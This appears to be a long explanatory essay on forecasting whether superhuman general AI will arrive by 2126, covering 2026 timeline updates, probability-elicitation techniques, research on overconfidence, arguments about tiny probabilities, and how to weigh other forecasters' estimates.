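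By August the group had two more ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, illustrate the second with a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

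5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Kokotajlo thought the current speed-up could be as low as 1.04, which would make the gain 0.04 and the wait about 44 months. Even this very pessimistic estimate delays the date by only two years, as long as the doubling continues.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method only sets the target inside the same larger model. The forecasts also had long tails. Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

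### From METR's figure to a forecast

Lifland and colleagues made their November revision five days after METR published its report. The report was their biggest single reason for the revision, and they translated its findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (Keeping 80% of a doubling gives the same figure, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.) Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

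They then reran the model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, discarding the futures that contradict the evidence. In the remaining futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 made the median later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

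The overall forecast was a judgement informed by these results. It was that, barring a deliberate slowdown, the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and that TED-AI, the milestone closest to superhuman general AI, has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The overall forecast is understandably less precise than "February". If a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and it seems to happen anyway, progress may really be that fast, but the model or the measurement may also be wrong. A search for errors in the model led to no strong conclusions. The February date is also based on a total acceleration of 1.7, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

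### Ord's case for wide uncertainty

Toby Ord draws a very different lesson from AI's progress. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that the best summary of when AI will arrive is "we don't know". He forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", which could take over the world if it wanted to and would make science and technology advance at least twice as fast. His median arrival date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred.

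One of Ord's reasons is that nobody knows how many hurdles remain. AI keeps going from poor to near-perfect scores on benchmark after benchmark, but there could be one more layer of ability to master or ten. Ord was impressed that AI had recently disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős. But mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, and Ord had seen no sign that AI could do this.

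He also expects the inputs to grow more slowly. Companies increased their computing power partly by spending more and diverting existing chips to AI, and they can't do either forever. Each year's new books and scientific papers add little to the text that models have already learned from.

Finally, the biggest recent advances came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and the model can try again thousands of times. Most work doesn't allow this kind of practice. Ord says that an AI learning to run a café profitably this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

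In early 2026, when time horizons were doubling every three and a half months, the post *METR Time Horizons* argued that at least one of three things had to be true: AI could master the benchmarks without becoming AGI, the pace was temporary, or AGI was coming in the late 2020s. If the pace was temporary, superhuman AI could still arrive in 2060 or 2100. Only the first possibility could mean no superhuman AI by 2126, and only if whatever the benchmarks miss stays out of reach for a hundred years.

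Ord's estimates imply that the chance of transformative AI by 2126 is roughly between 50% and 90%. His median falls before then, so the chance is above 50%. An 80% interval normally leaves 10% on each side, and the upper end of his is more than a century away, so the chance is below 90%.

Ord's probability of superhuman general AI within a century is probably much closer to 90% than to 50%, since he gives even odds of it arriving in the first 12 years. But his distribution has an unusually long tail. The lower end of his interval, three years, is a quarter of the median wait. A matching upper end would be four times the median, or 48 years, but Ord's is more than twice that.

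Ord's milestone also differs from the forecaster's. An AI might be able to take over the world without being able to write the best novels. Ord thinks that even a superintelligent system could start out like a brilliant graduate who lacks the experience to run Apple, and might need up to 20 years to perform at a senior level in some jobs. A delay of that length would matter a lot for a forecast to 2040 but very little for one to 2126.

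### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave considerable weight to similar doubts until recently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had watched AI's progress on problems with checkable answers and concluded that it would make similar progress in AI research.

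Patel and Ord disagree mainly about what AI research consists of. If it mostly means making small changes and keeping whatever raises a score, a computer can check the results and AI should improve at it quickly. If it depends on rare new ideas, progress may still be limited by how often somebody has one, even with AI doing most of the routine work. Ord spoke before METR's study, which favours Patel's view but doesn't settle the matter, because it mostly measured tasks with clear answers.

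One reader told Patel that they used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what he described. Patel largely accepts this observation in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and says he has long argued that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. Although the reader's experience is good evidence about most office work in 2026, it is weak evidence about AI in 2126.

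Ege Erdil, who worked with Sevilla on Laplace's rule, expects progress to take longer. In a 27 November debate described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The two differ by at least a factor of four in their odds on what will happen before 2029, since 20% is odds of 0.25 and 50% is odds of 1. They could differ much less about 2126. Somebody whose median for full automation is 2040 gives it a 50% chance by then, and a higher chance over the following 86 years. Most of the argument in late 2026 is about whether superhuman AI will take one year or fifteen, and either would be within the century the forecaster is asked about.

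### Why you can't expect to be persuaded

If forecasts keep moving earlier, a forecaster at 90% might expect to be at 95% by next year and decide to say 95% now. This is sometimes right, but not because past changes in a credence make further changes in the same direction more likely.

A coherent forecaster's present credence equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose your credence is 31% and you are about to see one of two equally likely test results. If one result would raise your credence to 50%, the other has to lower it to 12%, because the average of 50 and 12 is 31. If you thought both results would raise your credence, you would already have a reason to raise it.

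Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra used, points out that the direction of the next change can still be predictable. Suppose the forecaster at 90% gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in the next year. The credence rises to 100% if it arrives and falls to 85/95, or about 89.5%, if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore has a 95% chance of moving down by about half a point and a 5% chance of moving up by ten points, so the expected change is zero.

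The same principle limits how likely a credence is to double. Let p be your credence now and q the chance that it ever reaches 2p. If you stopped updating when it did, your average final credence would be at least q × 2p. That average has to equal p, so q can't be more than one half. Similarly, the chance of a tenfold rise can't be more than one in ten.

A forecaster at 31% should therefore have given at most a 31/90 chance, or about 34%, of ever reaching 90%. In the imagined histories, the probability of AI as good as today's is 0.31 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0.01, or about 7%, which is within that limit and low enough that the forecaster ought to be surprised by such AI. The same limit applies to the probability of "no". For a forecaster at 90%, "no" has a probability of 10%, and the chance of it ever doubling to 20% should be at most 50%. A forecaster who thinks they will more likely than not end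 up at 80% or lower one day should therefore already be below 90%.

Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that people would develop the sort of AI that could cause one. Together these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such AI existed. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science and strategy, he expected to be much more worried than that. He soon raised his 5% estimate to more than 10%.

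### Under-reaction and over-reaction

One sign of under-reaction is a string of revisions in the same direction. All three of the AI Futures Project's updates in 2026 moved its dates earlier. This is only weak evidence, because if each update were equally likely to move the dates earlier or later, all three would move the same way by chance one time in four.

A change of mind is more revealing when it responds to something people had already heard. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that their research was speeding up, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major update in November had probably made a mistake before then.

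Aaronson describes a more stubborn form of under-reaction. People say they will reconsider once AI solves a famous problem, but when it does, they say nobody ever doubted it could and name a harder one. The remedy is to write down beforehand what you would conclude. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did this for a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff, which the author thought very unlikely. If it proved true, the author's median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3. The author also estimated that such a speed-up would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, very close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred from METR's report seven months later. Readers can therefore check whether the author reacted as promised.

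Over-reaction often comes from hearing the same news several times. Cotra, Patel, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project all wrote about METR's report in November, and a reader who raised their credence after each article would have counted one study four times. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the updates towards earlier dates went in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50%.

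A forecaster can check for over-reaction by calculating the likelihood ratio that a change in their probability implies. Somebody who goes from 90% to 97% after reading METR's report has moved from odds of 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3.6. To justify that, they would have to believe that METR was 3.6 times as likely to find this acceleration if superhuman AI arrives by 2126 as if it doesn't. That is hard to defend, because the finding mostly helps to distinguish arrival in 2027 from arrival in 2037.

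A forecaster who gives superhuman AI a 90% chance of arriving within a century should lower that number as years pass without it. Suppose they put 60% on its arriving by the end of 2036, 30% on the following ninety years, and 10% on its not arriving in either period. If 2036 ends without it and they have learned nothing else, their credence should fall to 30/40, or 75%.

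## Turning intuition into a number and testing it

The forecaster calculated the 90% by imagining two sets of histories and comparing them, and could easily have made a mistake without noticing. One way to check is to answer the question again by intuition, going straight from the wording to a number. Most people who follow AI have some feeling about whether it will outperform the best humans by 2126, and that feeling may draw on things the calculation left out.

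It's best to write down the intuitive answer before calculating anything. The forecaster in this example has already calculated, so they put their notes away for a few weeks and try to forget the 90%. Their intuitive figures, like the calculated ones, only illustrate the method.

### Choosing between a ticket and a wheel

Many people find it hard to name a probability but easy to choose between two bets. The probability wheel is one tool that uses this, and *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* mentions it as a way to put numbers on experts' beliefs about disasters.

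Imagine a wheel of fortune with a green part whose size you can change. You can choose a ticket that pays $1,000 if somebody builds superhuman general AI by the end of 2126, or one that pays $1,000 if the wheel stops on green. Any payout comes on the last day of 2126. If half the wheel is green and you prefer the AI ticket, your credence is above 50%. You then enlarge the green part until you have no preference between the tickets, and its share of the wheel is your credence.

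The forecaster starts with 5% of the wheel green and takes the AI ticket. As the green part grows, they switch to the wheel ticket at 76%. Then they start with the whole wheel green and shrink the green part, switching to the AI ticket at 84%. They write down 80%.

They work from both ends because of anchoring. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* explains that experts tend to pick a starting point and adjust from it, usually too little. This can happen even when the starting point is arbitrary. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65.

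Anchors can distort small probabilities far more. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they first showed people examples, including the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples may have contributed as much to this difference as the format did, and experts with settled views are probably harder to sway. But many of the graduates seem to have thought only that extinction was unlikely, without having a number in mind.

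### Why a real bet wouldn't help

Betting real money normally makes people think harder about a probability, but not when the bet takes a century to pay. At 3% interest, about 5.2 cents in the bank today will grow to $1 by the end of 2126. A ticket that pays $1 then if superhuman AI has arrived is therefore worth about 4.2 cents today to somebody with a credence of 80%, and 4.7 cents at 90%. The half-cent difference gives people little reason to decide carefully between the two credences. The ticket's value also depends more on the interest rate than on the credence, since at 2% interest it is worth 11 cents to the person with a credence of 80%.

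Interest doesn't affect the choice between the two imaginary tickets, because both pay on the same day. But the choice can still understate the forecaster's credence if superhuman AI would make $1,000 worth only half as much to them, perhaps because everyone is rich. With a credence of 80%, the AI ticket is worth 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. If w is the green share of the wheel, the wheel ticket is worth w × (0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1) = 0.6w. The two are equal when w is 67%, so the forecaster would write down 67% despite believing 80%. They can avoid this by imagining a prize they would value equally with or without superhuman AI, or by asking themselves which event is more likely.

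Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, suggest another incentive for questions whose outcomes arrive too late to score: rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' judgements. Forecasters receive the reward within weeks. But this could encourage them to guess what is popular, so it is more useful for getting people to learn each other's arguments than for finding out what one person believes.

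### Asking again in other ways

A forecaster's answer may depend heavily on the method used to get it. Tversky later pointed to a large body of evidence that methods that should be equivalent produce systematically different answers, and the AI Impacts surveys are an example. The forecaster therefore asks the same question in several ways and checks whether the answers disagree.

The simplest variation is to ask about the opposite outcome. A few days after writing down 80%, the forecaster estimates a 25% chance that nobody will have built superhuman AI by the end of 2126. The two answers add up to 105%, so at least one is wrong. Wright et al. distinguish coherence checks like this one from calibration checks, which need outcomes.

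The forecaster can also name the years by which superhuman AI has a given chance of having arrived, such as 2034 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 75%. Statisticians call these points quantiles. People who question experts often ask for the range that covers the middle 80% of the possibilities, because experts are typically less overconfident about it, according to *Health Opportunity Costs*. If the forecaster gives superhuman AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2126, the upper end of that range, the 90% point, comes after 2126 or never.

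Asking for probabilities may work better than asking for years. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the population of Canada. Some gave the values they thought had a 1% and a 99% chance of being too high, and the truth fell outside that range 34% of the time instead of the expected 2%. Others gave the probability that the population was above a fixed number, such as 25 million, and the equivalent figure was 5%. But each group had only seven to nine people, and a small study of weather forecasters suggested the opposite.

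In another method, people place 20 chips, each worth 5%, in boxes that stand for different outcomes. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* reports that this seems to improve accuracy and reduce overconfidence, perhaps because people can see the whole forecast at once. The forecaster's chips end up like this:

| Superhuman general AI arrives | Chips | Probability |
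|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 3 | 15% |
| 2031–2040 | 5 | 25% |
| 2041–2060 | 4 | 20% |
| 2061–2100 | 3 | 15% |
| 2101–2126 | 1 | 5% |
| Later or never | 4 | 20% |

The first five rows add up to 80%. How the table divides time into rows can also influence the answer, because people tend to put something in each row. If the table had one row for 2027–2126 and five rows for later centuries, the forecaster would probably have put more chips after 2126.

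### Splitting "no" into causes

Four chips on "later or never" is still a vague answer. The forecaster makes it more definite by asking what would have to happen.

A government ban would prevent superhuman AI through 2126 only if it took effect before anyone built the system and held everywhere until then. The forecaster gives a 40% chance that the major powers agree on a ban in time and a 20% chance that it then lasts, so the chance of a ban preventing superhuman AI is 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%.

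A war or pandemic could stop the research. It would have to be terrible to prevent superhuman AI within the century, because a disaster that set AI back by thirty years in 2040 would still leave more than fifty years to recover. The forecaster puts the chance of such a disaster at 5%.

Finally, researchers could try for a hundred years and fail, because some ability is unattainable or nobody will pay what it costs to find out. The forecaster gives this technical barrier a 7% probability.

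The three figures add up to 20%. They can be added because the forecaster counts only the first cause to take effect when two occur in the same history. This total suggests that the earlier answer of 25% was a little high, and the forecaster keeps 80% as their intuitive figure.

Splitting an outcome into parts usually makes it seem more likely, because a list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten, so the forecaster should split "yes" as well as "no". The parts of "yes" might be AI that grows out of today's methods, AI that needs a new idea, and AI modelled closely on the brain. If "yes" then came to 90% while "no" stayed at 20%, the two would add up to 110%, and the forecaster shouldn't put much trust in either number until they had found which parts were too high.

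### How often confident people are wrong

All these methods help people say what they believe, but confident people are wrong much more often than they expect. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions and said how sure they were. The answers people were completely certain of were wrong about 20% of the time, and participants were willing to risk money on them.

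Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa had found something similar in 1969 with students who were mostly at Harvard Business School. The students estimated unknown quantities and gave low and high values for each, but the instructions for these values differed between groups. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the results:

| Low and high values | True answers that should fall outside | True answers that did |
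|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% points | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% points | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | Very few | 38% |

The students who were supposed to be surprised once in 500 answers did hardly any better than those who were supposed to be surprised once in 50. They seem to have known that they should give a wider range, but not how much wider.

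Even the ranges that should have contained half of the true answers contained only a third. *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa as saying that telling people to widen their ranges isn't enough, because the errors vary so much between people and between questions. Feedback did help. After Alpert and Raiffa showed two further groups their results and urged them to spread out their extreme values, the share of true answers outside the 98% range fell from 39% to 23%, which is still more than ten times the expected 2%.

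People can remain overconfident even when they have the relevant data. In a later experiment, people forecast quantities such as the American consumer price index and saw years of past values beside each question. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest values on the page as their range. They evidently took the inside view, preferring their own ideas about what would happen next to the past values.

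Weather forecasters do much better. In two studies, some of them gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one study and 21% in the other. Forecasters find out every day whether they were right. In a simulated factory, students gave ranges that should have missed 2% of the time, but these missed 7% of the time for events one day ahead and 32% for events three days ahead. Nobody has had feedback on a forecast of superhuman AI by 2126, which looks about a century ahead.

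A quiz could measure the forecaster's overconfidence and so help correct the 80%, but Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that this works only if the quiz is as hard as the real question. People are most overconfident on very hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones, so a correction based on a quiz of the wrong difficulty could go in the wrong direction. The experiments justify some caution about a figure like 80% but no particular adjustment, and they matter much more for people who are nearly certain.

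### "One in a million"

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published an online calculator for estimating how much to worry about AI. Users chose the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century from a menu that ran from 90% down to 0.01%. Some people complained that even 0.01% was far too high. One put the probability of merely human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less".

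Scott Alexander replied that almost nobody can be that sure of anything so complicated. He cited the general-knowledge experiments, in which people who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 were wrong 15% of the time. People who put it at one in a million were wrong 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they expected.

He then asked what a million such predictions would look like. A well-calibrated person who gives human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance should be able to make a million equally difficult predictions with the same confidence and get about one wrong. They might predict that nobody will find a simple technical fix for global warming, or that nobody will prove that P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. With 25 predictions on a page, a book as long as *War and Peace* holds 37,500, so a million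 would fill about 27 volumes. The P = NP prediction still held in late November 2026, but *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports talk of unpublished mathematical results that would make almost anyone less confident in the other predictions.

Alexander also pointed out that anyone who gives an event a tiny probability must give every route to it a tiny probability too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone alive, and a 1% chance that such people would then invent human-level AI within the century. The probability of this route alone is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, so the total probability must be at least that high. Somebody who accepts the first 1% but still puts the total at one in a million must think that such people would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of inventing human-level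 AI within the century.

His second route is the theory that a rat's brain already contains the hard part of intelligence and the rest is mostly a matter of size. If this theory has a 10% chance of being true, and researchers have a 10% chance of building an AI as capable as a rat, the probability of human-level AI is at least about 1%. Few of the people who said "one in a million" can have considered both routes and rejected them firmly enough to justify that number.

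Another problem with such a low estimate is that evidence can barely change it. Multiplying odds of one in a million by the forecaster's likelihood ratio of 20 gives a probability of one in 50,000. A coherent person who started at one in a million should also have expected at most a one in 500,000 chance of ever coming to think human-level AI was as likely as not.

### When a tiny probability is justified

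Alexander's argument doesn't rule out all tiny probabilities. If a lottery sells a hundred million tickets and draws one winner, you can safely give any ticket less than a one-in-a-million chance. You could write a million predictions that "this person will not win" and expect to get at most one wrong. You can be this confident because you know how many tickets there are and how the draw works, but no one has a comparable count of the ways the next century could go.

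Very specific hypotheses can also warrant tiny probabilities. The chance that a team of eleven in Lisbon will build the first superhuman AI on a Tuesday in March 2071 is well below one in a million, because each detail rules out most of the remaining possibilities. The forecaster's question has almost no such details, since any builder, any method and any date up to the end of 2126 would count.

Some people think Alexander's supporters are much too reluctant to use small probabilities. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, which is mainly about the risk of extinction from AI, objects to the habit of giving every imaginable disaster at least a 1% chance. It argues that probabilities in large systems are often very close to 0 or 1. The chance that twenty coin tosses all land heads is less than one in a million, and for forty tosses it is less than one in a trillion.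 Likewise, if superhuman AI required twenty separate breakthroughs, each with an even chance, it would be about as unlikely as twenty heads.

The coin figures are right only if the tosses are independent and the coin is fair. If there is a 1% chance that both sides are heads, the chance of forty heads is at least 1%, however small the figure for a fair coin. Breakthroughs in AI are also not much like independent tosses. The essay also argues from history, since every industrial and scientific revolution so far has slowed down long before producing a superintelligence. But there have been perhaps a dozen of those, which is too few to show that something happens less than once in a million tries.

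A stronger reply to Alexander is that his floor depends on where the 1% came from. If people say "1%" because it is the smallest percentage that comes to mind, then multiplying two such answers produces a floor that reflects anchoring. Someone who thought in "1 in X" might have given each step one in 10,000 and got one in 100 million. The argument needs some positive reason to think that a route is at least slightly plausible. The critics of the menu were right that a list ending at 0.01% pushes answers upwards. For the same reason, "one in a million" may have been more a figure of speech than an estimate.

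The quiz results may not transfer either, because quiz questions can be misleading in a way that forecasts aren't. For example, many people will confidently say that potatoes come from Ireland rather than Bolivia. But predicting a century of technology is surely harder than knowing where potatoes come from, and Alexander's argument holds even if forecasters are much more reliable than people answering quizzes. If they were a thousand times more reliable, their one-in-a-million claims would still be wrong once in 20,000 times, or fifty times too often.

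### The chance that the argument is wrong

Somebody might have a detailed argument for a tiny probability, and not just a strong feeling. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

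P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk. The total is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

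Serious flaws are not rare. One analysis of medical journals estimated that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15 because their model omitted the effect of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it from inside.

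The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. An influential analysis of one collider put the yearly risk from "strange matter", which might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected figure was even lower, but it depended on new assumptions.

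*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well be right, but the chance that it contains a mistake is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, a 10% chance that the risk is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less likely that the conclusion depends entirely on a mistake.

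Suppose a critic has an argument that the chance of superhuman AI by 2126 is one in a million. The critic is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the chance at 10% if it isn't. The possibility that the argument is unsound then adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% to the estimate, which is 5,000 times the original figure. To get back to about one in a million, the critic would need to be almost certain of an argument about technology that doesn't exist yet.

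### 99.9% sure that it will arrive

In late 2026, overconfident people are more likely to set the probability of superhuman AI too high than too low. Someone who has watched AI solve one famous mathematical problem after another may say that superhuman AI is 99.9% certain to arrive by 2126. This estimate is far less extreme than one in a million, but it has to pass the same tests.

If someone makes a thousand predictions with 99.9% confidence in each, about one should be wrong. Alexander found an example of how people do at this level in a survey of about 1,400 LessWrong readers. Around 80 of them were at least 99.9% sure that there were intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and around 170 were at least 99.9% sure that there weren't. One group had to be wrong, so at least 80 or so of these 250 people were mistaken, when their confidence implied less than one error.

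The neglected possibilities are now those in which the answer is "no". If there is a 5% chance that governments agree on a worldwide ban in time and a 5% chance that such a ban lasts until 2126, the probability of "no" is at least 0.25%. A 99.9% forecast leaves only 0.1% for all the ways the answer could be "no". The forecaster's own figures for a ban were much higher than these.

Ord and colleagues note that their formula is symmetrical, so doubt about an argument raises a probability close to 0 and lowers one close to 100%. If an argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and arrival is 99.9% likely if it is right and 50% likely if it is wrong, the probability of arrival is 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 95%.

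The best defence of 99.9% is that superhuman AI will arrive too soon for anything to stop it. Yet even the AI Futures Project's forecasts give at most a 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Taking that upper figure leaves a 35% chance that it takes longer. To reach 99.9% overall, one would have to think that AI still arrives by 2126 in 99.7% of those slower cases, even though they include the ones where governments had time to react or progress ran into an unexpected difficulty.

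### Reconciling 80% with 90%

The forecaster now compares the intuitive 80% with the calculated 90%. These are odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the calculated odds of "yes" are a little over twice as high. The two figures aren't independent, because the forecaster's feelings and the likelihood ratio both come from following the same news about AI. Their agreement that AI will probably arrive is therefore not extra evidence, and it would be wrong to raise the answer above 90% because of it.

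Averaging the two estimates would be less informative than finding which step of the calculation the forecaster would have to change to get 80%. The starting odds were 0.45, so reaching odds of 4 would take a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 20. The 20 came from dividing 200 by 10, where the 10 is the number of histories in which AI gets as far as it has today but superhuman AI doesn't arrive by 2126.

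The forecaster reviews those ten histories and notices that most of them involved a technical dead end, whereas splitting "no" had shown bans as the largest cause. Impressive AI gives governments more reason for a ban, so the histories that reach today's AI and then stop should include more bans. The forecaster therefore raises the ten to 15. The ratio falls to 200/15, or about 13, which lowers the odds to 6 and the probability to 86%.

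They settle on 86% rather than 80% because they can't justify part of the intuitive figure. They had given 7% to a technical barrier they couldn't identify, and they suspect they were partly reluctant to go near 90% on a question about the year 2126. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for 80% and 90% would also have given 86%, since √(4 × 9) = 6, but it wouldn't have shown which assumption was at fault.

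The forecaster should be a bit suspicious of this reason, because it moves the estimate towards their own gut feeling. They can ask whether they would have looked for missing bans if the wheel had given 95%. If they would instead have looked for reasons to raise the estimate, they should look for those too before settling on 86%.

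## Weighing other people's forecasts

So far the forecaster has used other people's arguments but not averaged in their numbers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He granted that the evidence was far from watertight, so he started with the experts' number, which he took to be a one in two chance that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within the century. He then considered how badly things might go if that happened. His final figure was one in ten, which implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if AI does outperform humans.

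Ord's estimate of one in two was a fair reading of expert opinion. The century he considered ended around 2120, between the dates by which respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks (2061) and all occupations (2136).

Someone who has never studied AI can adopt the experts' consensus forecast, which protects them from their own odd ideas but also passes on any mistake that most experts share. This stops working if the experts defer to the consensus too, because people who only repeat it add no information to the judgments of the few who started it.

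### When to move

You have good reason to move towards another person's forecast if they know something you don't or might have caught a mistake of yours. If your neighbour has just heard on the radio that it will rain and you haven't, it makes sense to take an umbrella. If you both heard the same broadcast, her opinion only confirms that you heard it correctly.

Suppose two people have read the same public evidence about superhuman AI, which puts the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. One of them has also talked to chip engineers and the other has studied arms treaties, and each has learned something with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Both are now at odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6, or 86%. When they compare notes, the right answer is:

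4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, or 90%

If one of them instead treated the other's odds of 6 as a new likelihood ratio, they would count the public evidence twice and get odds of 6 × 6 = 36, or 97%. If neither had learned anything privately and both were at 86%, they should stay there.

Real forecasts don't separate public evidence from private information, so it helps to ask for the reasons behind them. Most people who forecast AI in late 2026 have read about METR's report and the mathematical proofs, which the forecaster has already used. Their numbers are mainly a check on how the forecaster read that evidence. Someone who read it and reached 40% is more useful for this than someone who reached 88%, since the forecaster must disagree with the first person about some step.

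### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. They worked for four months, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. On questions too distant to score, the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's judgements. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives each group's median probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists:

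| Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The groups' forecasts differed widely for 2050 but much less for 2100. Five AI experts are too small a sample to be representative, and the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

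During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to this question shrank by 42%. They may have learned from each other, or their answers may have converged because they were rewarded for predicting other people's judgements. Either way, when thirty people have discussed a question for months, their answers are no longer independent.

In the organisers' follow-up survey, which offered no rewards and involved no teamwork, the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. A straight line between the superforecasters' tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 would give about 42% for 2070. Part of the gap must come from the changed definition of AGI, which now required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. More superforecasters also answered the follow-up.

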